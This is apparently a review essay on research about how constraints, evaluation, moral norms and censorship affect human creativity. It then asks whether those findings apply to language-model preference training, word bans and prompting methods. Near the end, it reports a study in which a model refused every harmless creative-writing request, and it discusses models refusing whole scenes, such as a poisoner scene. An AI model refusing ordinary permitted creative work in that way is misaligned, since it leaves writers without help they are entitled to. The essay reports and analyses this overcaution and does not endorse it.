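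Haught-Tromp's experiments offer partial support. The required noun promoted something unfamiliar, but no rule precluded familiar ideas, so students could still mention cake. The requirement alone was evidently enough to help. In *Integrated Constraints in Creativity* (2023), Haught-Tromp, writing as Tromp, calls a constraint "exclusionary" if it rules something out, such as cake, and "focusing" if it directs the writer toward something, such as a frog. An experiment comparing the ban, the requirement and both together on the same rhymes would show whether combining them matters.

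### Evaluation, surveillance and reward

The best-known evidence that constraints hurt creativity comes from the psychologist Teresa Amabile, whose experiments mostly concern pressures from other people rather than limits on the work itself. In *Social Influences on Creativity*, Amabile, Goldfarb and Brackfield (1984) had women students at Brandeis University write a five-line poem to a strict pattern. The experimenter supplied the noun "Joy" for the first and last lines. The second line was two adjectives, the third three verb forms, and the fourth a phrase or sentence of any length.

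The students believed the researchers wanted the poems for a study of handwriting. Half of them were also told that expert judges would analyse both the handwriting and the content, and that they would get a copy of the evaluation. Ten poets later rated the poems without knowing which students had been told this. They rated the poems by students who expected an evaluation as clearly less creative.

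Everyone in this experiment worked under the same tight constraints, including a required noun. Their work could still vary in creativity, and expecting to be judged made it less creative. A strict form can therefore be harmless, or even helpful, while the social conditions around it reduce creativity.

The researchers also varied whether the students worked alone or alongside three others, which made no difference to the poems. In a second experiment, forty women made paper collages, and some believed someone was watching them. Expecting evaluation again lowered creativity, but surveillance had only a weak negative effect. Later writers, including Haught-Tromp, say both surveillance and evaluation reduce creativity, although the evidence here is much stronger for evaluation.

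Amabile argues that such pressures weaken intrinsic motivation, the desire to do something for its own sake. *Motivation and Creativity* (Amabile, 1985) tested this more directly on 72 people who were seriously involved in writing. Each wrote a poem about snow and then read a short story. Next, one group spent five minutes ranking external reasons for writing, such as impressing teachers or earning money from a bestseller. A second group ranked internal reasons, such as the pleasure of playing with words, and a third ranked nothing. All three groups then wrote a poem about laughter.

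The three groups' snow poems were about equally creative. On the laughter poems, the group that ranked external reasons scored 15.74, compared with 18.78 for the group that ranked nothing and 19.88 for the group that ranked internal reasons. Five minutes of thinking about money and approval lowered the ratings, at least for the next poem, even though nobody had promised the writers anything or threatened to judge them.

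The earlier experiment fits the explanation less well. Students who expected an evaluation were less satisfied with their poems, but they reported no less interest or enjoyment than the others. Students who worked beside others reported less interest and enjoyment, yet their poems were just as creative. If lost interest were the whole cause, the students who reported less interest should have written the less creative poems.

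The tendency to fall back on familiar responses may be part of the answer. Amabile, Goldfarb and Brackfield cite an experiment by Matlin and Zajonc in which people gave faster and more common word associations in front of an audience than when alone. Social pressure may therefore push people towards familiar answers, which is the opposite of what requiring a particular noun does.

Contracted rewards, which people agree to in advance for doing a task, can also lower creativity. *Perspectives on the Social Psychology of Creativity*, by Amabile and Pillemer, describes a 1971 experiment by Kruglanski, Friedman and Zeevi with high school students. Those who expected a reward wrote less creative stories and titles, and enjoyed the work less, than those who simply volunteered. Amabile's 1985 paper also describes a study of puzzles in which one method works several times in a row and then stops working.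 Adults who were paid took longer to give up the old method than adults who were not.

Psychologists disagree about how generally rewards harm creativity, and some have found that rewarding people for originality can make them more original. A writer who is paid for an unusual story, rather than just a finished one, has a reason to avoid the quickest route instead of taking it.

In these experiments, Amabile and her collaborators randomly assigned people to different conditions of the same task and had the same judges rate all the work. The harm from expected evaluation therefore can't be due to differences in method between studies, which Damadzic and colleagues concluded explain more than the type of constraint does. The harm may still be smaller or absent in other groups, since all the participants in the 1984 experiments were women at one university.

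### Too many constraints, or at the wrong time

Haught-Tromp's rhyme experiments compared one required noun with none, so they can't show where the benefit ends. It must end somewhere, because a student who had to fit a harp, a frog, a kite and a vest into two rhyming lines of eight syllables each would have few possible solutions. Haught-Tromp argues more generally that with enough constraints, each step allows only one next step, and the task is no longer creative.

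The right number of constraints probably depends on the task. Acar and colleagues conclude that it takes fewer constraints to harm radical projects, which aim at something fundamentally new, than projects that improve an existing product. They also note that researchers have rarely tested how several constraints combine. Moreau and Dahl did, and found that limits on what people could design made their work more creative only when the deadline left them enough time to search for a solution.

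The timing of a constraint also matters. In *Timing is everything* (Medeiros and colleagues, 2018), about 300 students developed a plan for a restaurant under constraints that varied in type, number and timing. The researchers assessed the students' work on identifying the problem, combining concepts, generating ideas and evaluating ideas, as well as their final proposals. Constraints improved the final proposals when students received them before identifying the problem. Constraints also helped students evaluate ideas.

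An early constraint can change what people take the problem to be. Students who know from the start that their restaurant will have no kitchen can design it around food that needs no cooking, while those who learn this after writing the menu have to cut dishes their plan depended on. The experiment supports introducing constraints early, but it doesn't show that every late constraint does harm. Constraints helped with evaluation, so a late one might still help people choose between finished ideas.

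### What separates help from harm

The helpful constraints in these experiments gave people something specific to work with and left them many ways to use it. Having to put a frog in a birthday rhyme focuses people on the writing, whereas expecting an expert to judge their work distracts them from it. *Constraints that Help or Hinder Creative Performance* (Roskes, 2015) proposes a similar distinction for people who are trying to avoid failure. It predicts from theory that constraints that take up mental resources will reduce their creativity, while those that channel these resources will increase it. This would explain why limiting the task can help an anxious worker, while adding demands on memory or attention makes things worse.

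For a constraint to help, people also have to care enough to search further. Haught-Tromp cites a 2014 study by Medeiros, Partlow and Mumford in which constraints on the task helped only motivated participants. An unmotivated student can meet the requirement with the first rhyme for "frog" that comes to mind.

Skill may make constraints either more or less helpful. Stokes's argument implies that experts need constraints more than beginners do, because experts have more habits to escape. But Haught-Tromp describes research by Dahl and Moreau in which more skilled participants enjoyed a task less, and felt less competent and independent, when the experimenters specified the outcome. That study didn't measure the creativity of the results, so it can't show which effect is stronger.

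How a person interprets a constraint may matter as much as the constraint itself. Acar and colleagues expect a constraint to become harmful sooner if people see it as an attempt to control them, and later if they see it as a challenge. Medeiros (2024) argues that researchers have spent too much effort looking for one overall effect of constraints, when the effect depends on how people perceive them. This would help explain the mixed results, but few of the experiments described here measured perception, so the idea still needs direct tests.

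Choosing your own constraint seems to matter less than the examples of poets and painters suggest. Close invented his own rules, but the students in Haught-Tromp's first experiment were assigned nouns such as "frog" or "harp", and they benefited about as much as those who later supplied their own. Even those later students chose only the words, without knowing that a rule was coming. Choice over the task itself may matter more, since Amabile's 1985 paper lists restricted choice about whether and how to take part among the things that lower creativity. People can apparently do well with a rule that someone else made up, as long as they want to do the task and the rule leaves them something to discover.

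## Moral and social prohibitions in human creative work

Safety rules for language models mostly prohibit content, unlike a requirement to put a frog in a rhyme, which gives the writer a subject. Their closest human counterparts are professional ethics, state censorship and norms against offensive speech. Psychologists have done less research on how these affect creativity than on the effects of deadlines or budgets. The most relevant experiments concern a norm that many people expect to stifle ideas.

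### Political correctness before brainstorming

In *Creativity from Constraint?*, Goncalo, Chatman and colleagues (2014) divided 264 students at two American universities into groups of three, which were all men, all women or mixed. Before the main task, some groups spent ten minutes listing examples of political correctness that they had seen or heard of on campus. The researchers wanted to remind them of the norm against sexist language without ordering them to follow it. The other groups went straight to the main task. Every group had ten minutes to think of businesses that could replace a badly run restaurant.

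The researchers counted each group's ideas, leaving out repeats. Two coders who didn't know which groups had discussed political correctness rated the novelty of every idea from 1 to 5.

| Groups | Discussion beforehand | Ideas | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-sex | None | 28.0 | 1.64 |
| Mixed-sex | Political correctness | 43.4 | 1.89 |
| Same-sex | None | 46.8 | 1.67 |
| Same-sex | Political correctness | 29.2 | 1.68 |

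Mixed-sex groups produced 55% more ideas after the discussion, and coders rated those ideas as more novel. Same-sex groups produced 37% fewer, though their ideas were no less novel. The gain and the loss almost cancelled out, so the norm had almost no effect on the average number of ideas across all groups.

In mixed groups, the only man or only woman offered about 16 ideas after the discussion and 9 without it, which accounts for nearly half of the gain. Goncalo and colleagues report that it made no difference whether men or women were in the majority. But their accepted manuscript gives identical statistics for this test and the matching test on same-sex groups, so one set is probably a copying error.

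To check whether any opening conversation would have had the same effect, the researchers had more mixed-sex groups begin by listing examples of polite behaviour, or of "interpersonal behaviors" in general. These groups produced about 32 ideas each, well short of the 43 reported earlier. The comparison is useful but not fully randomised, because the extra groups took part in a later semester.

### A clear rule in place of a vague one

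Goncalo and colleagues attribute the gain to reduced uncertainty. Most people in a mixed workplace already know they shouldn't be sexist, but are less sure what will count as sexist. Men may keep an unusual idea to themselves in case it offends someone, and women may do so in case the group dismisses it. Repeating a conventional idea is safer. If everyone has the same explicit norm in mind, they can spend less effort guessing how others will behave.

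A survey of 62 students who expected to join a mixed group fits this account. On a seven-point scale, men worried more than women about offending someone (3.7 versus 2.7), while women worried more that others would criticise their ideas (4.5 versus 3.2).

The researchers also argue that the norm works because people expect punishment for breaking it. In a separate online test, people who had just given examples of political correctness expected harsher social consequences for sexist language than people who had given examples of politeness or sensitivity. People expect this punishment for offensive remarks, so someone who suggests turning the restaurant into a bowling alley has little reason to fear it. This may explain the apparent conflict with Amabile's finding that people write less creative poems when they expect experts to judge them, since those experts judge the creative work itself.

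The second experiment tested the role of uncertainty with 73 mixed-sex groups. Each student first wrote about a time they had felt either certain or uncertain about how to behave with someone of the opposite sex. The experimenter then told some groups to be as politically correct as possible. Coders watched videos of the groups and rated how uncertain the members seemed, from 1 to 5, based on hedges such as "Maybe I'm wrong, but..." and requests for reassurance.

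| Students recalled feeling | Told to be politically correct | Ideas | Novelty | Observed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | No | 21.9 | 2.90 | 3.94 |
| Uncertain | Yes | 27.8 | 3.02 | 2.30 |
| Certain | No | 31.2 | 3.20 | 2.47 |
| Certain | Yes | 31.9 | 3.11 | 2.05 |

Without the instruction, groups that had recalled uncertainty produced significantly fewer and less novel ideas than groups that had recalled certainty. With the instruction, the differences were smaller and no longer significant. Goncalo and colleagues conclude that the norm protects mixed groups from the effects of uncertainty.

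That conclusion is too strong for these data. A significant difference in one condition and a non-significant one in the other don't show that the two differences are unequal. The statistical interaction, which tests this directly, was not significant for either the number of ideas or their novelty. The instruction also had no significant overall effect on either measure. It did make groups look less uncertain, so the experiment supports the first step of the explanation better than the second. The groups that seemed uncertain also had fewer ideas, but running out of ideas could itself make people hedge and ask for reassurance.

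The reason same-sex groups did worse after discussing political correctness is less clear. Goncalo and colleagues suggest that the norm seemed irrelevant to them and may have confused or distracted them, but the second experiment couldn't test this because it included no same-sex groups. By the researchers' account, same-sex groups also had less uncertainty for a norm to remove, so the norm would have hindered them without helping much. Mixed-sex groups were probably under some pressure to avoid sexism in both conditions, so for them the experiment seems to compare a clear prohibition with a vague one rather than with complete freedom.

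### When the task involves the forbidden subject

Neither experiment measured whether the ideas were useful as well as novel. *Political Correctness Promotes Workplace Creativity According to Cornell Research*, an opinion piece in the student newspaper The Cornell Review, calls the standard for creativity weak and unrealistic. This criticism is partly fair, since the average novelty rating in the first experiment was below 2 out of 5 in every condition, so even the best groups mostly had ordinary ideas. A bigger problem is that no independent team seems to have repeated either experiment, and the second didn't clearly reproduce the gain from the first.

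The choice of task also limits what the results show. Goncalo and colleagues chose a task unrelated to sex differences because most work is unrelated to them. A norm against sexist remarks rules out hardly any ideas for a shop or a café. The researchers accept that such a norm might hamper groups whose task is to discuss discrimination or diversity.

In a 2006 study by Norton, Sommers and others, white participants had to ask questions to work out which photograph a partner was looking at. Many avoided asking about the person's race, especially if their partner was black, even though the answer would have narrowed down the possibilities. A novelist writing a bigoted character could have a similar problem, because the scene needs some of what she feels she mustn't say. The brainstorming experiments suggest that rules about how people treat one another can help them think about something else,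 but they don't show that banning a subject helps people write about it.

### Ethical people and ethical workplaces

*In Bounds but Out of the Box* (Winchester and Medeiros, 2021) combined 278 effects from 23 articles on ethics and creativity more broadly, and found a positive relationship between the two. In separate analyses, ethical decision-making, leadership, culture and thought were each positively related to creativity, but none of these relationships was statistically significant.

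The overall relationship is also tiny. After Winchester and Medeiros removed three outlying effects, the correlation was 0.04, so differences in ethicality accounted for less than 0.2% of the differences in creativity. About three quarters of the 275 remaining effects seem to depend on two pairs of measures, so they are not 275 separate pieces of evidence. One questionnaire about ethical culture supplied 120 of them, apparently always paired with the same measure of how innovative an organisation is. Another 88 came from one test of ethical decision-making, apparently paired with one test of creative thinking.

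Most of the articles, though not most of the effects, concern leaders. Researchers usually define an ethical leader as someone who behaves properly and encourages employees to do the same, including by disciplining those who don't. Employees who trust such a manager may feel safer suggesting an odd idea, but the manager hasn't banned any content. Surveys of employees also can't establish causation, because a well-run company might have both honest managers and inventive staff.

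One of the included articles, *In Line and Out of the Box* (Liu, Liao and colleagues, 2020), found that people who felt more responsible for the ethics of their own actions and those of others around them were less creative. The finding held in two field studies of employees, one in the United States and one in China, and in two experiments. Liu and colleagues argue that watching for violations takes time and energy, and that a person whose role is to uphold rules finds it hard to take on a role that involves breaking with convention.

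The relationship was weaker under ethical leaders. In the team experiment, this was because people felt that the leader had taken on some of their responsibility. The mixed-sex groups may have benefited similarly, if a clear norm saved them from working out the limits themselves. In both cases, a prohibition would reduce creativity partly because policing it takes effort.

Another meta-analysis, by Storme, Celik and Myszkowski, seems to contradict Winchester and Medeiros. It covered 36 studies and found that more creative people tend to be more unethical, according to PsyPost's *More creative people tend to also be more unethical*. The two reviews address somewhat different questions, since much of Winchester and Medeiros's evidence is about leaders and organisations, not about whether creative individuals are honest. Neither result shows how imposing a rule on a person's work affects that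 work.

### A retracted study of cheating

Winchester and Medeiros's analysis also includes a paper that *Psychological Science* has since retracted. In *Evil Genius?* (2014), Francesca Gino and Scott Wiltermuth reported five studies suggesting that dishonesty makes people more creative. Later researchers took this as evidence that people think more freely once they feel unconstrained by rules. If so, moral rules would directly make people less creative.

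In the fourth study, 178 people played a virtual coin-toss game in which they could gain by cheating, then had a minute to think of uses for a newspaper. In the paper's data, cheaters averaged 8.3 uses and everyone else averaged 6.5.

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2023) explain why they believe someone altered these data in *Data Falsificada (Part 3)*, a post on their blog Data Colada. The file listed the 135 non-cheaters in perfect order, from the fewest uses to the most. The 43 cheaters were in the same order except for 13 rows. For example, one row with 13 uses came between rows with 4 and 5. When the bloggers replaced the values in those 13 rows with ones that fitted the order, the difference between cheaters and non-cheaters was no longer statistically significant.

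The journal retracted the paper in July 2023 at the request of Harvard University, Gino's employer, according to *Harvard Business School is withdrawing papers from its dishonesty expert* (Gordon, 2023). Gino's lawyers said that she considered the retraction necessary but disputed the alleged discrepancies, because no original data were available for comparison. Gino has denied falsifying data. The bloggers write that, as far as they know, none of her co-authors helped collect the data in the studies they examined.

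The retraction removes the best-known experimental evidence that breaking moral rules makes people more creative. It doesn't undermine the small positive average in Winchester and Medeiros's analysis. The retracted paper linked dishonesty with creativity, so excluding it would, if anything, raise that average slightly.

Research on the reverse effect, of creativity on honesty, is also inconsistent. In *Creative thinking does not promote dishonesty*, people played a game in which they could cheat, before and after a task that required either creative thinking or simple sorting by rules. They cheated more the second time, but there was no credible evidence that the type of task made a difference.

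### Why telling people to avoid something can fail

Even someone who accepts a prohibition may find it hard to follow. In one experiment in *Design Fixation* (1991), Jansson and Smith asked engineering students to design a coffee cup that wouldn't spill. The instructions ruled out straws and mouthpieces, but some students also saw an example design that had both. These students used the banned features more often than students who hadn't seen the example. Jansson and Smith called this tendency to stay close to a known design "fixation".

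*Constraining Effects of Examples in a Creative Generation Task* (Smith, Ward and Schumacher, 1993) found the same tendency in more imaginative work. Participants invented toys or creatures from another planet. Some first saw three examples with features in common, such as creatures that all had four legs, antennae and a tail. Those who saw examples tended to give their own inventions the same features, and telling them to make their inventions as different as possible from the examples didn't reduce the copying.

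One reason may be that people don't notice everything they borrow. Someone trying to be different might give a creature purple fur and wings without considering whether it needs four legs. An instruction to be different doesn't specify which features to change.

Another possible reason is that people must keep a forbidden idea in mind to avoid it. In a 1987 experiment, Daniel Wegner and others told people not to think of a white bear and to ring a bell whenever they did. They thought of it more than once a minute on average. When they were later free to think of the bear, they did so more often than people who had been free to think of it from the start. A writer who keeps checking a page for anything offensive may likewise find it hard to think about much else.

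More specific warnings can work. Chrysikou and Weisberg (2005) showed people a flawed design and told some of them to avoid its problematic parts. Those people copied the flaws much less than people who saw the design without the warning. Knowing exactly what to leave out lets people check for it but doesn't give them a better idea, so Stokes pairs each ban with a direction to explore.

Most of these experiments tested the effect of examples that people had just seen. A novelist with a general rule against depicting cruelty has no such example in front of her, so she may not become fixated in the same way. Fixation is more likely if the rule comes with vivid examples of what it forbids.

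### Writing under censorship

Literary censorship is much harsher than any prohibition a psychologist could impose in a laboratory, yet some writers have credited it with good effects. The poet Lev Loseff, who emigrated from the Soviet Union in 1976, argued this in *On the Beneficence of Censorship* (1984). He wrote about Aesopian language, which hides a forbidden meaning behind an innocent one.

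Loseff describes two kinds of device in such writing, "screens" that hide the forbidden meaning from the censor and "markers" that alert the reader to it. One of his main examples is Evgeny Shvarts's wartime play *The Dragon*, in which a knight tries to free a town whose people have grown used to their dragon. The fairy tale, which could pass for an attack on Nazi Germany, is a screen. Details that reminded audiences of life under Stalin could serve as markers. An author writing this way has to find images with two meanings, and readers have to look for the second one.

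This account plausibly explains how a ban on direct statement can lead to inventive indirect statement. But writers used that invention to get the forbidden meaning past the censor. If Soviet censorship had worked perfectly, there would have been no Aesopian literature. That literature also depended on readers who knew what writers couldn't say and on censors who missed the hidden meaning or let it pass. Even Shvarts's screen worked only briefly, because the authorities stopped a production of *The Dragon* in 1944.

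The surviving books are also a biased sample. When the Soviet police arrested the short-story writer Isaac Babel in 1939, they took his manuscripts, and no one has found them since. The KGB seized Vasily Grossman's novel *Life and Fate* in 1961, and it survives only because friends had hidden copies. Nobody can count the books that writers abandoned or never dared to begin. A fair test of Loseff's argument would have to weigh these losses against the works that censorship improved, and compare both with what the same writers would have produced without censorship.

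## Which findings about people apply to language models

People write better greeting-card rhymes when they have to include a particular word, such as "frog" or "harp". This finding supports the claim that restrictions do not harm language models, but only if whatever helps people also operates in a model. Psychologists have proposed several explanations for the effect, and some depend on things a model may not have.

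### Motivation, company and habit

People wrote less creative poems after five minutes of thinking about money and approval, which Amabile attributed to a loss of intrinsic motivation. Nobody has established that a language model has any intrinsic motivation to lose. The "reward" in reinforcement learning is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust the model after it has answered, whereas a student who expects payment can think about it while writing. The experiments on payment therefore give no reason to think that reinforcement learning makes models less creative, although it may do so in other ways.

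The finding about social ease is also hard to apply to language models. A norm against sexism seems to have helped Goncalo and colleagues' mixed-sex groups by making members less unsure how others would react. A model that answers one user isn't part of a group. AI agents can work in groups, however. In *LLM Review* (2026), agents commented on one another's science fiction drafts, then revised their own without seeing the others' revisions. This outperformed the methods the researchers compared it with. A simple explanation that doesn't involve social ease is that agents can't copy revisions they haven't read.

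Habit is a more promising parallel. Haught-Tromp argues that people who are free to write anything settle for the first usable idea. A language model also has a most likely answer to any request, and researchers can often measure its probability. If a birthday rhyme must mention a frog, the stock rhyme about cake no longer fits, and other words can become more likely whether or not the model has feelings.

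Telling a language model not to use a word can make the model more likely to use it, much as people told not to think of a white bear may think of one. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested such instructions on a Qwen model with seven billion parameters. The model failed most often when the forbidden word was the most natural answer. In over a quarter of the failures, mentioning the word in the instruction had raised the chance of the model using it. The cause may differ from the human one, since a person may think of the bear while checking for it, whereas a model may repeat a word just because the prompt contains it.

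### Blocking the typical answer or rewarding it

Even if people and models have similar habits, a restriction can either block a habit or strengthen it. This leads to an argument against using the psychological findings to defend preference training:

1. The task constraints that helped people kept them from settling for their most typical response.
2. Preference training makes a model's typical responses more likely.
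3. Findings about one restriction apply to another only if both affect typical responses in the same way.

It follows that the findings about people don't show that preference training makes a model more creative by narrowing its output.

The first premise fits the rhymes and Chuck Close's portraits but is partly an interpretation, since Haught-Tromp didn't record which ideas the students rejected. The second premise has good support, because judges tend to prefer familiar text and the training objective can turn a slight preference into a near-certainty.

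The third premise is the easiest to dispute. A constraint may also help people by leaving fewer options, so that they explore each one more thoroughly. But narrowing a model's range doesn't automatically have this effect. When training makes a model less likely to write about laundromats, it writes about lighthouses more often without developing the idea any further.

If the argument is right, a distributional restriction is more like a habit than a rhyme scheme. A habit supplies the first line that comes to a poet's mind, and a rhyme scheme can make the poet reject it. The closest human case is a painter who keeps using a style because it was successful.

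A defender of preference training can reply that it removes bad answers as well as unusual ones. In the Olmo 3 comparison, a model acting as judge preferred the assistants' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Haught-Tromp called constraints helpful because judges gave the rhymes higher ratings, and the defender can apply the same standard to training.

Favorable ratings are a good reason to use an assistant, but they don't support the analogy between preference training and creative constraints. Having to include a frog in a rhyme seems to improve it by pushing the writer away from stock phrases. Preference training can improve the average story by making incoherent ones rarer, even if the remaining stories are more conventional. Someone who wants to defend preference training can cite the ratings directly, without comparing it to the rules of a sonnet.

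The second premise also doesn't hold for every form of preference training. DivPO, for example, rewards the most unusual answer that is good enough, which is closer to the effect of the required noun. The argument applies to ordinary preference training, where nothing offsets the preference for typical answers.

### Permanent limits and single works

Haught-Tromp's students knew which noun they had to use, and each requirement applied to only one rhyme. Preference training, by contrast, changes the model for every later task, and users don't get a list of what it has made less likely. A novelist who asks for a story and gets one with a lighthouse may not realise that the lighthouse is the model's default until she has seen several of its stories.

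A helpful constraint could also become a habit if it were permanent. If every birthday card had to mention a frog, frogs would soon be as predictable as cake. Close gave up his own rules when they became too familiar. The rhyme experiments found a benefit after the required nouns were removed, but only within the same session, so they don't show that a permanent rule would help.

The studies also measure different things. Haught-Tromp's judges rated single rhymes, while most of the evidence against post-training concerns how much a model's answers differ from one another. A constraint can improve individual answers and still make them more alike.

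In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked five models for ideas on 81 design problems, such as an irrigation system, and on versions of each problem with an added adjective. Surprising adjectives made individual ideas more novel but the set of ideas less varied. Part of the gain in novelty comes from how the researchers measured it, which was by distance in meaning from ideas for the plain problem. An idea could score higher just by reflecting the adjective.

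Telling the models briefly to go beyond obvious answers also raised novelty, often more than elaborate methods borrowed from human designers did. But different models still gave similar ideas, many of them involving digital technology.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues wrote a program that counts the character names a model has used and steers it towards new ones. The program cut the chance that two randomly chosen characters share a name from 7.3% to 0.4%. Three readers then compared pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced each story. In ten pairs, a majority agreed on which story was more creative, and in seven of those they chose the one with the model's usual names, though chance could easily explain the difference.

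### Many requirements at once

*CS4* (Atmakuru, Nainani and colleagues, 2024) also tested constraints on models directly, giving six versions of small models 7, 15, 23, 31 or 39 requirements for a story. GPT-4 first wrote a basic story without seeing the requirements, and the model under test then had to revise it to satisfy them, in about 500 words. Another language model rated the result's coherence and the share of requirements it met, and the researchers multiplied these two numbers to get a score from 0 to 1.

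All the models did worse as the list grew. The results for three stages of an early OLMo model, on requirements taken from human stories, work out as follows:

| Version | 7 requirements | 39 requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| After SFT | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| After SFT and DPO | 0.71 | 0.37 |

The advantage of DPO over SFT alone shrinks from 0.16 to 0.04. Even the remaining advantage may reflect length, because longer stories have more room to meet requirements. The DPO version's stories had a median length of 843 words, compared with 572 for the SFT version.

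Atmakuru and colleagues suggest that preference training helps a model select good stories like those in its training data, but does little to help it compose new ones. Few existing stories would meet 39 requirements, so the advantage would disappear with a list that long. This is plausible, but they didn't compare the stories with the training data. The advantage could also disappear because a small model can't keep track of so many requirements.

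They also treat a smaller drop in score as a sign of creativity, which is doubtful. By that measure, the base model is the most creative of the three OLMo versions, mainly because its score started lower. A model that failed at every level would have no drop. At 39 requirements, both post-trained versions still scored well above the base model, which supports the objection that training removes poor output.

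The test starts at seven requirements, so it can't show whether a single requirement would have improved the stories. It covers only the range where Acar and colleagues' inverted U would predict harm. Adding requirements mostly didn't change the variety of wording much, so the test gives no sign that a longer list makes a model's stories more diverse.

### Bans on the usual answer

*Benchmarking Language Model Creativity* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested a ban on habitual solutions, called denial prompting. GPT-4 solves a programming problem, and the researchers' program identifies the techniques in GPT-4's solution, such as a loop. The next version of the problem forbids one of those techniques. The process repeats up to five times.

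They applied this to 199 easy problems, each with 30 correct human solutions for comparison. A technique counted as new if none of those solutions used it. The combined score counted new techniques only in programs that worked and obeyed every ban.

| Bans | Correct and obeys the bans | New techniques | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.2% | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 8.1% | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 11.5% | 0.9% |
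| 3 | 1.6% | 12.4% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 13.2% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 15.3% | 0.0% |

Blocking the usual solution led GPT-4 to more unusual ones, but most of them didn't work. The combined score peaks at one ban, which looks like an inverted U. That peak is uncertain because only about 32 programs were correct with no bans, and about 16 were both correct and compliant with one ban. GPT-4 was also a weak programmer by current standards. A stronger model might keep writing working programs under more bans, so the position of the peak probably reflects the model's skill more than creativity in general.

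A ban can also just replace one repeated choice with another. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues forbade each model's twenty most common character names, the chance that two characters shared a name fell to about 1.6%, a large improvement. But the models began repeating new names, such as Hemlock in Google's Gemma, and the share of names found in an official register of English-language names fell from 52% to 20%. Llama 3.3, which had rarely named its characters, started naming them and kept choosing Zorvath and Zephyrine. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names didn't help at all.

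This fits Stokes's view that a ban works best when paired with a direction to explore. If a model can't use the name Elias and has no other guidance, it may use its next most likely name every time. The program that tracked names worked better because it had the model propose several sets of names and then chose among them.

How a program enforces a ban may also matter. In the game Taboo, players describe a word for others to guess without using a list of related words. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, had two models play it in Italian. For a small Gemma model, they either listed the forbidden words in the prompt or made the model backtrack whenever it wrote one. When Gemma was also the guesser, the right word was among its ten most likely guesses 17% of the time with backtracking and 11% with the prompt. The researchers suggest that blocking words pushes a model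 towards less obvious, more precise paraphrases, while instructions make it overcautious. However, they did not measure how creative the descriptions were.

### Requirements that supply something new

A required noun gives the writer something to use and means that a stock phrase alone is not enough. In *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, Agrawal and Goyal (2026) tested a looser version of this constraint by putting an unrelated random word before requests such as "Name 10 Hollywood actors". They sent each of 100 requests 100 times. The median number of different answers rose from 18 to 35 for one small Gemma model, but only from 16 to 18 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Using more random words, up to ten, brought no clear further gain.

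Unlike the people in the frog experiment, the models didn't have to use the word. The researchers say that meaningless strings of letters worked too, which would suggest that the word's meaning hardly matters. But they report identical figures for strings and words, which may be a copying error.

Some added requirements can help a model by directing it towards answers that are more likely to succeed. *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?* (2026) found that models usually produced more drug-like molecules when asked for a related property, such as being easy to synthesise, than when asked for drug-likeness itself. Molecules with the related property are more often drug-like to begin with. This raised the success rate, which is only part of creativity.

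*Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most successful use of requirements to increase variety. Its program has a model list the decisions that a piece of writing involves, then list several options for each decision in turn. A random number generator picks among the options. For a story about a dog, it might pick historical Japan as the setting, and the model would then list roles for a dog there. Five decisions with four options each give 1,024 possible plans. Finally, the model has to write a story that follows the chosen plan.

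On open-ended chat requests, with 256 answers per request from Claude Opus 4.8, this method made the Vendi score 7.1 times as high as ordinary sampling. The researchers counted only answers that scored above 95% of the average quality of ordinary ones. Another model judged quality, but for chat it checked only whether answers were valid. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the method's answers were as original or well written as ordinary ones. The method also produced new kinds of story. When asked for a horror story about a Singapore apartment, Claude wrote several in the second person, while every other method produced only third-person stories.

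The gains grew as models became better at following instructions, even when their ordinary answers became less varied. This is a serious objection to the idea that post-training only narrows a model. The same training that makes a model default to lighthouses can also make it better at writing about a laundromat when that subject is assigned by a user or chosen at random.

The variety, however, comes from the dice, which give each story a different set of requirements. If the program chose historical Japan every time, one story might be fresher than usual, but the whole batch would share a setting. Preference training is more like this, because it pushes every story toward the same kinds of choices.

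### When a model refuses a writer

Psychology applies most directly when a person does the writing. A writer has motives, habits and feelings about being judged, and when a model refuses to help with a scene, she may find another way to write it or give up on it.

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, studied refusals of harmless requests with 22 creative writers. The writers brought unfinished work and three requests they would normally make: one for planning, one for turning ideas into text and one for reviewing a draft. A version of GPT-4o refused every request, in several tones. It explained why the request was inappropriate for AI and what AI lacked, then suggested three other activities. Each writer saw at least 18 refusals.

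Some refusals prompted useful reflection. One writer, who had planned to edit whatever the model produced, decided to look for more real experiences to draw on. Another, who had wanted new ideas, decided to think more about the ones already there. Writers were more receptive to refusals when they had asked for creative help than when they wanted facts or grammar corrections. They generally wanted a refusal to include both an explanation and an alternative.

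Timing mattered, but less simply than in the restaurant experiment, where early constraints improved the final plans. Some writers disliked refusals at the very start, when their thoughts were unclear and they might "give up easier". Others found a refusal merely disruptive once they knew exactly what they wanted to write.

Writers also responded to tone. Some took personal criticism as a challenge, while others found it hurtful or out of place in a tool. This fits Acar and colleagues' expectation that people cope better with constraints they see as challenges than with those they see as attempts to control them.

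The study doesn't show that refusals make writing better. Qin and colleagues recorded writers' reactions and intentions, but nobody rated finished work. The writers knew in advance that the model would refuse, and it usually offered them something else to do. A novelist who unexpectedly gets "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that" when asking for a murder scene has less to work with. Qin and colleagues also mention earlier research in which some writers said refusals limited their exploration, while others said they made them examine their text and methods.

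### Topic, style and probability

A restriction on a topic does the most harm when a story needs the forbidden material. A crime novelist who can't include a working recipe for poison can still write nearly any plot, and if she knows the rule she can plan around it from the start. If a model refuses every scene with a poisoner, she can't use it to write those scenes. In one experiment by Goncalo and colleagues, mixed-sex groups benefited from a prohibition, but the prohibition didn't concern the subject they were working on. The human evidence therefore suggests that narrow, clear limits on topics should do little harm to creativity and that broad or vague ones can do a lot. It gives little reason to expect either kind to improve a story about the forbidden subject.

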